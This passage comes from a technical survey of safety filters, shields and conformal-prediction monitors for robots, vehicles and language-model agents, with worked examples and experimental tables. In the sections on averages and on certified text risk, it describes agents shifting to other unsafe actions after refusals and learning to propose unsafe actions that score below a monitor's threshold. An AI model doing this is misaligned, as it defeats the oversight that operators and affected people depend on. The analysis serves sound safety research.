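Real controllers update at intervals, so the system can cross the boundary between two updates. If the car's filter updates every 0.2 seconds, a car 41 metres from the wall at 20 m/s passes the test, but at the next update it is 37 metres away and can no longer stop in time. Borquez enlarges the tube to include every state from which the system could enter it within one interval if the proposed control were as bad as possible.

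In simulations of a small robot among obstacles, with 100 runs at each update interval, the original filter kept 5 to 11 runs safe, while the filter with the enlarged boundary kept 67 to 86 safe. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to the value function, which still assumes continuous control. This filter did better with longer intervals, probably because they enlarge the boundary more, adding a wider margin than the delay alone requires.

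The value function also takes a lot of computation. Borquez's robot has only a position and a heading, but the calculation used a grid of about 5 million points. Each added dimension multiplies the size of the grid, and exact methods become impractical beyond about six dimensions. Engineers then train a neural network to approximate V, but they lose the guarantee by doing so.

### Correcting as little as possible

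The other common design uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter limits how quickly h may shrink. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give the condition for a system that moves in steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

where α is between 0 and 1. Among the controls that meet this condition, the filter applies the one nearest to the proposed control. The permitted loss shrinks along with h, so the system slows down as it approaches the edge.

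In the car example, let h equal V and let it shrink by at most half its current size per second. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the margin is 20 metres, so it may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. It would shrink by 20 metres per second without braking and not at all with full braking, so the filter brakes at half strength. The table compares the two filters for a car moving at 20 m/s whose driver does not want to brake.

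| Distance to wall | V | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | no braking | no braking |
| 80 m | 40 m | no braking | about to start |
| 60 m | 20 m | no braking | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | no braking | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

If the driver never brakes, the switching filter does nothing until 40 metres and then brakes at full strength for four seconds. The barrier filter starts at 80 metres and takes longer to slow the car, but never brakes harder than about 3.7 m/s². A careful driver who intended to brake at 4 m/s² from 50 metres would never notice the switching filter, but the barrier filter would already have slowed the car over the previous 30 metres.

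The switching filter minimises how often it intervenes, while the barrier filter minimises how much it changes the control at each moment. A larger α makes the barrier filter start braking later and brake harder, so it behaves more like the switching filter.

### What a perfect filter costs a learning agent

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well a learning agent can eventually perform, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. The paper's perfect filter is the maximally permissive rule for zero risk, extended to continuous controls.

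The agent trains with the filter in place and receives the reward of the action that the filter applies. The filter lets only safe actions reach the environment and passes every safe action unchanged, so the agent can take any safe action by proposing it. The agent therefore has the same choices, rewards and next states as a planner who knows in advance which actions are safe, so the best achievable long-run reward is the same for both. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place.

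The benchmark is the best policy that never fails, since a policy that risks failure might earn more reward. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes, and the agent must keep using the same filter after training.

The assumption that the filter passes every safe action fails when the designer can only approximate the safe region by a smaller region inside it, as with the pessimistic safe set of an uncertain model. The filter then blocks actions that lead to safe states it cannot certify. The agent stays safe and still converges, but only to the best policy within the smaller region. Suppose a robot can deliver ten parcels an hour through a narrow corridor or seven by going around it. If the filter cannot certify the corridor, the robot delivers three fewer parcels an hour, however long it trains. If the corridor were the slower route, blocking it would not reduce deliveries.

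Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated robot car with 40 to 72 sensor readings, using a learned fallback policy. One filter used a neural value function and reduced safety violations but did not eliminate them. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. This second filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its agents earned at least as much reward as those trained with the two comparison methods.

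The stopping test accepts only a subset of the safe states, because it rejects any state from which the learned policy fails to stop in time, even if that state is safe. The theorem doesn't cover this test, so the high rewards show only that the blocked actions mattered little in these two tasks.

### Tightening the constraints

Most barrier and reachability filters depend on a model of how the system moves. An early way to allow for errors in that model was the *predictive safety filter*, which Wabersich and Zeilinger developed for learning agents in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). This filter makes a new plan at every step instead of computing a safe region in advance. The plan must begin as close as possible to the proposed control, obey all constraints and end in a set of states already known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the filter can't find a new plan,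 it follows the rest of the previous one.

Wabersich and Zeilinger surround each plan with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and they tighten the constraints by the width of the tube. Suppose a robot in a corridor has 1.5 metres of clearance on each side, and the possible error grows by 0.1 metres per step if corrections are ignored. At step 10 the plan must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line, and after step 15 no plan is possible. The filter would then reject a route that the robot could easily follow by correcting its position along the way. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that some bounds on model error are prohibitively large for this reason, and their own method accounts for the system's ability to steer back toward the plan.

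### Keeping a bank of plausible models

A fixed tube also stays wide after observations have ruled out most of the errors it covers. AL-Sunni and colleagues instead keep a bank of candidate models, each with its own values for unknowns such as wind, drag and payload. At every step, each model predicts the system's latest movement, and the filter adds up the model's squared errors over a short recent window. It retains every model j whose total error Eⱼ satisfies

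Eⱼ ≤ E_min + η,

where E_min is the lowest total and η is a tolerance. The filter then applies the control nearest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition under all retained models.

With η = 0, the filter normally uses only the best-fitting model. If η is large enough, it keeps every model in the bank and becomes a worst-case filter. Old observations drop out of the window, so a discarded model can return when the wind changes.

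The safety guarantee requires that some control meets all the conditions and that at least one retained model does not overestimate safety, as measured by the barrier. The filter cannot verify the second requirement during operation, and AL-Sunni and colleagues chose η by experiment.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend through five gates. The wind reversed three times without warning, and an unknown payload added 30 percent to the drone's mass. The bank held 11,341 models, and they ran each filter from 26 starting positions.

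| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model bank, all three tolerances | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, with a robustness margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Two other adaptive filters | 69% and 62% | 92% and 100% | 62% each |
| Worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case filter was safe only because it made the drone climb out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. This is weak evidence against worst-case filtering in general, because that filter applied its condition only to total thrust, while the model-bank and adaptive filters also controlled the drone's tilt. When a real drone flew past an obstacle in wind from a fan, the model-bank filter kept all eight flights safe, while a filter with a fixed model broke the safety limit in six of eight.

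Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.05 added constraints but reduced the total correction over a flight from 42.6 to 31.6 on the paper's scale. The drone also kept farther from the obstacles. An earlier correction can avoid a larger one later, so making the smallest possible change at each moment does not ensure the smallest total change. Gu and Zhu similarly found that, for language-model agents, a stricter rule can lead to fewer refusals.

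### A filter that bounds its own restrictiveness

Even with an exact model, a filter that plans as it goes may miss a safe plan and block a safe control. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) limit this error in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*.

Their filter calculates where the proposed control would take the system, then simulates N random sequences of future controls from that state. If at least one sequence avoids failure, the filter passes the proposed control and stores a safe sequence as a backup. If all N fail, it applies the next control from the backup it stored earlier.

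Park and colleagues call a filter *ε-restrictive* if it intervenes only when a randomly drawn sequence would be safe with probability at most ε. They prove that their filter has this property with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 sequences.

The reasoning resembles that for trials without harm, except that the filter now searches for a safe outcome. If more than a fraction ε of the sequences were safe, N independent draws would all fail with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.1, 350 draws already bring this below 10⁻¹⁶, so the formula is cautious.

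β is the chance of missing the safe sequences when they make up more than ε of the distribution. It is not the share of interventions that are mistaken. Nor is ε the probability that a safe plan exists. Many safe plans may exist when the filter intervenes, provided that the filter would rarely draw any of them.

Suppose a robot can get past an obstacle only by turning left, but the filter's sampling distribution almost never produces left turns. All the samples fail, so the filter stops the robot even though it could easily turn left. The bound still holds because left turns have a low probability under that distribution. A filter that sampled only driving forward at full speed would stop the robot in front of every obstacle and satisfy the bound for any ε.

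In the experiments, how often the filter intervened also depended on the distribution from which it sampled plans. Park and colleagues compared a distribution that can form several clusters of plans, such as one on each side of an obstacle, with one that forms a single cluster. On a grid of robot positions, using 757 samples each, the filter intervened at 4,672 positions with the multi-cluster distribution and 5,730 with the single-cluster one. At every position where either filter intervened, at most 0.4 percent of newly drawn sequences were safe, well within the 10 percent bound. In a separate run, the robot using the single-cluster filter got stuck before reaching its goal.

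Changing the distribution reduced interventions by 18 percent, while using 20 times as many samples with the better distribution reduced them by less than 4 percent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

They also tested the filter on vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights, with 100 cases for each number of vehicles:

| Vehicles | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Cases with an intervention |
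|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

With five vehicles, at least 23 of the 38 cases with an intervention would have ended without a collision anyway.

### When the fallback is missing or dangerous

In Park and colleagues' robot experiment, every backup plan ends with the robot at a standstill, which the filter treats as safe forever. This is reasonable for one robot among fixed obstacles, but on a motorway, the driver behind may hit a car that stops. If the designer's list of failures leaves out rear-end collisions, the filter can cause one without violating its guarantee.

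Sometimes no control meets the filter's conditions. When this happened in the drone simulation of AL-Sunni and colleagues, the program applied the proposed command without correcting it. Every collision they observed with the three adaptive filters came after the filter had failed to find a control that met its conditions.

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, consider a group of robots that must each choose a control without knowing what the others will do. Each robot first looks for a control that meets the safety condition whatever the others choose. If there is none, it stays close to a known safe policy, and the robots share the remaining safety margin equally. This fallback always has a solution, but someone must first have found a safe policy for the whole group.

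Guardrails for language models usually respond to danger by refusing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that an agent in the middle of a task may cause harm by doing nothing. For example, if an agent is steering a car toward an obstacle and the guardrail blocks its output, the car keeps moving toward the obstacle.

ReGuard is a guardrail that applies the switching filter to text. It uses a small language model, trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator, to estimate how close an agent would come to failure after a given action and to choose actions that keep the agent away from failure. ReGuard passes the agent's action while this estimate is positive and otherwise substitutes its own. It needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so one guardrail can protect several agents.

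In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the driver received only a written description of the scene. Pandya and colleagues first let each recovery policy drive by itself:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
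| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models were not trained for this task and are well behind current ones, so it is more useful to compare ReGuard, which learned from what happened several steps later, with the policy trained on single actions.

As a monitor, ReGuard rejected only about 1 percent of the actions after which the best possible driver could have stayed safe. But it let through 44 percent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, because it overestimated that policy's ability to recover.

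Pandya and colleagues also compared it with a guardrail that detects danger and stops. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it refused, whereas a real car would still be moving. No more cars reached the goal with this guardrail than with none. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much, because the guardrail's monitor looked only one step ahead and often intervened too late to recover.

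In the shopping test, an agent had to get a basket's total below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. Refusing to act would leave the customer over budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight baskets, while three smaller models succeeded with four or five. With only eight baskets, a difference of two or three is too small to establish much.

### When prediction does not help

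ReGuard learned from outcomes in a simulator, which many real tasks lack. Other guardrails use a general language model to predict an action's outcome. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four agents on office workflows and simulated household tasks. In one setting, agents could choose to consult the predictions. In another, the guardrail checked proposed actions, blocked those with dangerous predicted outcomes and prompted the agent to revise them.

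The table shows how scores changed from no prediction to the blocking guardrail. The office scores are out of 100, and the last column gives the percentage of household tasks the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

| Agent | Rule-following, office | Task completion, office | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
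| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The blocking guardrail helped all four agents follow the office rules better, but three of them completed fewer household tasks safely. It also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the office and three times as many in the household. Optional predictions had mixed effects, and two agents followed the office rules less well with them.

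Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent. Irrelevant text raised its rule-following score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Reversed predictions produced the highest rule-following score, 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from interrupting the agent, whether or not the predictions are right. The rule-following score counts violations of permissions and information boundaries, so an agent can score well while leaving most of its work undone, even if someone was depending on that work.

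These results do not contradict those of Pandya and colleagues, because the guardrails differed. Zhao and colleagues tested guardrails that left the agent to find an alternative, while Pandya and colleagues' guardrail learned from simulated outcomes and supplied its own recovery action.

### Choosing the least harmful action

If no action is certain to be safe, including the fallback, a least restrictive rule leaves no action to allow. The supervisor then has to compare the harm each action might cause.

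The earlier car, 37 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, will collide under every available control, so all of them count as unsafe. Full braking is still clearly the least harmful choice for this car, because it reduces the impact speed to about 5.5 m/s, whereas a filter that passes the driver's command lets the car hit the wall at 20 m/s.

The comparison is harder when stopping also has costs. Suppose an agent is paying salaries, and the supervisor estimates a 2 percent chance that the remaining payments contain an error costing $50,000. The expected cost of continuing is $1,000. Before the first payment, stopping might cost only $100 in delay, so the supervisor should stop the agent. Halfway through, stopping might leave 100 people unpaid at a cost of $5,000, so continuing is less harmful.

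The choice also depends on how the supervisor treats uncertainty. If the chance of an error could be anywhere between 1 and 15 percent, the expected cost of continuing could be as high as $7,500. A supervisor that minimises the worst case would stop the agent even halfway through, leaving the 100 people unpaid.

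## What do conformal safety sets guarantee?

A supervisor that weighs one harm against another needs to know how likely each one is. Many monitors give only a risk score, such as a neural network's output between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.2 need not mean that harm follows in 20 percent of cases. *Conformal prediction* turns such a score into a rule with a stated error rate. It needs no model of how the world responds, and it works even with a poor score, because it uses only how the score ranks a set of labelled examples. But the error rate is an average over cases like those examples, and operators can easily mistake it for a stronger guarantee.

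### The rank argument

Suppose a designer has 99 *calibration examples*, which here are known unsafe actions left out of the monitor's training data. The monitor gives each one a risk score. The designer wants the monitor to let through at most 5 percent of unsafe actions, so it allows a new action only if its score is below the fifth lowest of the 99.

This works if a new unsafe action and the 99 old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that the 100 actions were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new action is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest score to highest. It passes only if it has one of the five lowest ranks, so its probability of passing is 5 in 100. Tied scores can only make the rule stricter.

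With n unsafe examples and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. At an error rate of 5 percent, k is zero if there are fewer than 19 examples, and the rule must block everything. With 19, it allows only actions that score below all of them. The rule needs at least 99 examples to allow any action at an error rate of 1 percent, and at least 999 at 0.1 percent. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used this method to tune warning systems for drivers and for robots that grasp objects.

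These numbers are small compared with the 299 clean trials that a 1 percent limit required in the section on uncertain models, because the conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. The actual set may be an unlucky one. With 99 examples and continuous scores, the true error rate has a 44 percent chance of being above 5 percent and a 2.5 percent chance of being above 10 percent. With 19 examples, these chances are 38 and 14 percent. A designer who wants 95 percent confidence that this particular threshold meets the 5 percent limit has to use the second lowest of the 99 scores instead of the fifth, and needs at least 59 examples to allow any action.

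### Three different error rates

The rule ensures that the monitor allows only a small fraction of the unsafe actions. An operator may care more about what fraction of the allowed actions are unsafe, which also depends on what the agent proposes and on how well the score separates safe actions from unsafe ones. In each row below, the agent proposes 10,000 actions and the monitor allows exactly 5 percent of the unsafe ones.

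| Unsafe proposals | Share of safe actions allowed | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions let through | Unsafe share of allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5 | 7,920 | 0.06% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 250 | 4,000 | 5.9% |
| 9,000 | 80% | 450 | 800 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 250 | 50% |

In the last row, the score carries no information, so the monitor allows 5 percent of safe actions and 5 percent of unsafe ones, which still satisfies the guarantee.

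The operator may care most about how many episodes end badly. Suppose the monitor lets through 5 percent of unsafe actions, and an agent proposes 20 unsafe actions in each episode. If the monitor's errors are independent, at least one unsafe action gets through in 64 percent of episodes. If the 20 proposals are nearly identical, the monitor may allow all of them or block all of them, in which case the figure is 5 percent. If no episode has more than one error, the figure is 20 × 5 = 100 percent. The guarantee for single actions therefore puts no useful limit on how many episodes include an unsafe action that gets through. To keep that figure to 5 percent however the errors are related, the monitor would have to let through at most 0.25 percent of unsafe actions, and guaranteeing that rate takes at least 399 unsafe examples. Language-model agents that try again after a refusal, like those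 Gu and Zhu describe, make long runs of unsafe proposals more likely.

A designer can instead treat each whole episode as one calibration example. The guarantee then applies to episodes, but the designer has to collect enough episodes that ended badly.

### The same promise with two different scores

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrated a monitor in this way on whole sequences of movements. A robot arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The monitor used a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict what the robot's sensors will register after a planned movement. If the predicted chance of a spill was too high, the monitor switched to a fallback plan. One version had only a camera, which could not show the rice until it came out. The other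 also had a touch sensor on the gripper.

Before calibration, the camera-only version predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. The version that also used touch did this for one of 50. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set each version's threshold so that it would let through about 12 percent of dangerous pours. The thresholds were 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 for camera and touch.

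In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each monitor allowed 14 percent of the pours, close to the target. With an empty bottle, when every pour was harmless, the camera-only monitor allowed 18 percent and the one with touch allowed 60 percent. The camera-only monitor could barely distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so it came close to the target by stopping most pours of either kind. Adding touch made the rule far less restrictive at the same error rate.

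Calibration also cannot fix a bad fallback action. In a second task, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A safety filter that had learned from camera images alone left the pan on the hotplate in 85 percent of trials. When Kim and colleagues also trained the world model to predict infrared images, the filter lifted the pan every time, even though it still had only the ordinary camera during testing.

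### Averages and rare cases

The stated error rate is also an average over different kinds of unsafe action. Suppose 90 percent of unsafe actions are file deletions and 10 percent are payments, and the monitor lets through 2 percent of these deletions and 32 percent of these payments. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 percent, which matches the stated rate. Statisticians call this a *marginal* guarantee, while a *conditional* guarantee would hold for deletions and payments separately. The designer can get a conditional guarantee by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of action. This requires at least 19 unsafe examples of each kind, and is possible only for kinds that somebody has thought to list.

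The average also holds only while the mix of unsafe actions stays the same. An agent that keeps meeting refusals when it tries to delete files may turn to payments. If payments grow to half of its unsafe actions, 17 percent of all unsafe actions get through, even though the monitor and the threshold haven't changed. The new actions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, because the monitor's refusals changed what the agent proposes. Training can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to propose unsafe actions that score below the threshold.

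Separate thresholds for deletions and payments would protect against a change in the mix of the two, but not against a change in the payments themselves, such as a new kind of fraud that the monitor scores as harmless.

### Predicting a set of possible states

Conformal prediction can also be applied to the state instead of the action. Most shields in the earlier sections require the true state, but a neural network that estimates it from camera images will sometimes be wrong. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, make the network output a set of possible states. They calibrate the network on labelled images so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Their shield allows an action only if an ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set.

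Suppose the set for an aircraft on a taxiway contains one position near the left edge, which rules out steering left, and one near the right edge, which rules out steering right. If the aircraft's heading also makes going straight too risky in either position, the shield cannot allow any action. Scarbro and colleagues call this being *stuck*. A higher confidence level requires larger sets, which leave fewer actions that are safe for every member.

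If the set contains the true state, the shield allows only actions that the ordinary shield would permit. Scarbro and colleagues want to conclude that this holds with the chosen probability at every step, but they point out that the calibration images would have to come from the shielded system's own runs. The designer needs calibration images to build the shield, and adding the shield changes which states the aircraft visits. They suggest building a shield, collecting images while it operates, recalibrating and repeating, but leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee.

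A proven bound covers whole runs when perception is perfect and the shield never gets stuck. If the shield allows only actions whose lowest achievable risk is at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Risk can therefore accumulate over a run, as in the earlier four-step example.

In their experiment, a small wheeled robot in a simulator stood in for the aircraft. It had to follow the centre line of a taxiway, and the network sorted each camera image into one of five positions and one of three headings. The images came from random placements on the taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues tried confidence levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 percent and calculated the outcomes over up to 30 steps. Higher confidence led to fewer failures but many more stuck runs. At 95 percent, the conformal shield completed more runs than a shield that used only the network's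 best guess. At the higher levels it often completed fewer, because it so often had no action to allow.

### Using history as well

A conformal set doesn't distinguish likely states from unlikely ones, and it doesn't account for observations before the latest image. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses both the likelihoods and the earlier observations. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives imperfect observations instead of the state. The supervisor maintains a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation.

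The supervisor has to estimate from data how often each state produces each observation. Scarbro and Mangal bound these probabilities with the Clopper-Pearson intervals described earlier. Since many observation models fit the bounds, the supervisor tracks a range of beliefs. It allows an action if an ordinary shield would permit that action with probability at least β under every belief in the range.

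One of their examples has two states, and the action in question is safe only in state 1. The supervisor begins with a belief in state 1 of between 40 and 60 percent. It then receives an observation that state 1 produces 70 to 90 percent of the time and state 2 produces 20 to 40 percent of the time. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would put the belief at 0.73 and allow it.

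This method can handle one of the two kinds of change that break exchangeability, a change in how often each state occurs. If the shield makes the aircraft spend more time near the edge of the taxiway, each state still produces each observation with the same probability, so the bounds remain valid. Fog would change those probabilities and could push them outside the bounds.

Scarbro and Mangal compared their shields with the conformal shield on the simulated taxiing task, in runs of 20 steps. In the table, the single-belief shield uses one best estimate of each observation probability.

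| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At 95 percent confidence, the conformal shield failed in three quarters of the runs. The sets could still contain the true state 95 percent of the time, because the chance of at least one miss can grow over 20 steps. The position set and the heading set also both have to be right at each step. At 99.5 percent confidence, the shield failed far less often, but mostly because it stopped the aircraft from doing anything.

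The interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often, and the single-belief shield completed the most runs. The difference between 25 and 22 percent in the last column is within the margin of error. The comparison also assumed that nothing had shifted since calibration, so it did not test the conditions where the interval method should have its main advantage.

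None of these shields made the aircraft reliable, because the images left its position too uncertain. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, each observation almost identified the state, and every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could run completed at least 97 percent of runs. A simple shield with good perception can therefore do better than an elaborate one with poor perception. The interval shield was also slow, taking about 83 milliseconds per decision on their main taxiing task, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield, and it was impractical on the two largest models.

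The interval shield's guarantee covers whole runs but is weak. If an ordinary shield permits each action with probability at least β, and a permitted action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, then H steps are safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, this lower bound is 36 percent. In the main taxiing test, 66 percent of runs avoided failure at this setting.

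### The smallest set is not always the most useful

A shield that checks every state in a set guards against the worst state in it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show that this is the right way to decide for someone who wants to maximize the value that the result will reach with probability at least 1 − α. Financial analysts call this value the *value at risk*. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose a suitable prediction set, then take the action with the best worst case in that set. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains that any set with the right coverage gives a valid guarantee, but only a well-chosen one gives the highest guaranteed value.

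The smallest set is not always the best. Suppose a delivery robot sees something on the pavement that may be leaves (80 percent), broken glass (10 percent), paper (6 percent) or cloth (4 percent). Driving on is worth 10 unless the object is glass, which would puncture a tyre. Going around is always worth 6. The designer requires sets that contain the true object at least 90 percent of the time.

- The smallest such set contains leaves and glass. Driving on has a bad worst case, so the robot goes around and is certain to get 6.
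- A larger set contains leaves, paper and cloth, and also has a probability of 90 percent. Driving on is worth 10 in every case, so the robot drives on.

Adding paper and cloth to the set does not make the shield more restrictive, because driving on is fine for both. A method that minimises the size of the set always adds the most probable possibilities first, so it would include the glass. Kiyani and colleagues show that, in general, applying a threshold to a score does not produce the most useful sets, whichever score is used. For a shield, whether the states in the set permit the same actions therefore matters more than how many states there are.

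The example also shows that the value at risk ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are. The robot would make the same choice if a puncture meant a loss of 1,000, even though the average loss from driving on would then be 91. An operator who cares about the size of rare losses needs a different objective.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not give the probability of each member, so someone who has only the set cannot calculate an expected value. For a risk-averse person in that position, the best available rule is to plan for the worst member, provided the error rate is at most 50 percent. A supervisor with trustworthy probabilities may do better by using them, as the single-belief shield did in the taxiing test.

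### A guarantee for each action

The guarantee of Kiyani and colleagues is marginal, meaning that it limits the error rate across all decisions together, so one action can be much more dangerous than the rest. If a hospital operates on 4 percent of its patients, the overall error rate could stay below 5 percent even if every operation turned out worse than promised. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require the limit to hold separately for each action the system takes.

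Calibrating a separate threshold for each group does not solve this directly, because the groups depend on the thresholds. Widening the prediction set for a surgical patient may make another treatment look better, which moves the patient into a different group. Zhu and colleagues therefore calibrate the thresholds for all actions together, one per action, and prove that the guarantee holds for every action if the examples are exchangeable.

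They tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions, at a target error rate of 5 percent. It was the only method they tried that met the target for every action. It recommended quarantine for 2.72 percent of patients, while the other methods never did. Its sets contained an average of 3.373 diagnoses, slightly more than the 3.252 in those of Kiyani and colleagues. Sets this large do little to narrow down the diagnosis, but they are meant to support a choice of treatment, so they can include any diagnosis for which the chosen treatment is good enough.

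The stronger guarantee can make a system more cautious. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a specialised action that is excellent in a few easy cases and poor elsewhere, and a default action that is moderately good everywhere. Near the boundary between them, their method may fall back on the default even when the specialised action would be better. Their upper bound on this caution is also loose for rare actions. With 1,000 calibration examples and an action chosen 2.72 percent of the time, the bound does not rule out sets that always contain the truth.

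### A certified risk score for generated text

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies related methods to text from a language model. The model writes one claim at a time, and a guardrail checks each claim when it is complete. If the guardrail flags a claim, the system deletes it and generates another. After too many failed attempts, the system randomly changes the model's internal state to make a different continuation more likely.

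To certify a configuration of this system, Kang and colleagues run it on calibration prompts and average the risk scores of the answers. They then calculate an upper bound on the average risk for new prompts. For example, if the average score on 200 prompts is 2 percent, the bound is about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 models with requests designed to provoke harmful answers. When they set a limit of 10 percent, every configuration they certified stayed below it.

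The bound applies to the average over prompts, so a few prompts may have a much higher risk. More seriously, "risk" here is the guardrail's own estimate that a text is unsafe. Suppose half of a model's answers to some type of request are harmful, and the guardrail passes all the harmless answers and 10 percent of the harmful ones. If the system keeps generating answers until the guardrail accepts one, about 9 percent of the final answers are harmful, but the guardrail rates them all as safe, so the certificate would show a risk near zero. Measuring the true rate would require calibration answers judged independently of the guardrail, for example by human reviewers.

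### Protecting harmless inputs instead

The rank argument works equally well for safe examples. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use it to limit how often a classifier flags legitimate emails as phishing or spam. They calibrate on n legitimate emails and give each new email, with suspicion score s, the value

p = (1 + number of calibration emails that score at least s) / (n + 1).

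A small p means few legitimate emails look as suspicious as the new one. If the emails are exchangeable, at most 1 percent of legitimate ones have a p of 0.01 or less. With 2,000 calibration emails, the system flags a new email at this level only if no more than 19 of them score as high or higher. Bista and colleagues use several levels, so an analyst reviews moderately suspicious emails and the system blocks only those with a p of 0.005 or less.

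The table compares this method with an ordinary threshold, chosen on a separate validation set to flag at most 1 percent of legitimate emails. BERT is a small language model trained for the task, while the two larger models, both now old, had no task-specific training.

| Classifier | Unwanted emails caught, ordinary → conformal | Legitimate emails flagged, ordinary → conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.6% → 99.5% | 0.8% → 0.6% |
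| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% → 87.5% | 4.0% → 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% → 56.4% | 1.5% → 0.1% |

The conformal threshold kept all three below 1 percent, but GPT-4o missed almost half of the unwanted emails. It had used only ten different scores, so the threshold could move only in large steps, and the next lower threshold would have flagged too many legitimate emails. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave finer scores, and GPT-4o then caught 73.2 percent of the unwanted emails and flagged 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones.

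The limit can fail when the emails differ from those used for calibration. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one collection of emails, and it then flagged 2.1 percent of the legitimate emails in another. They note that the error rate can rise by no more than the largest change in the probability of any event. A change of 3 percentage points could therefore raise the error rate from 1 percent to 4, but an operator rarely knows how large the change is.

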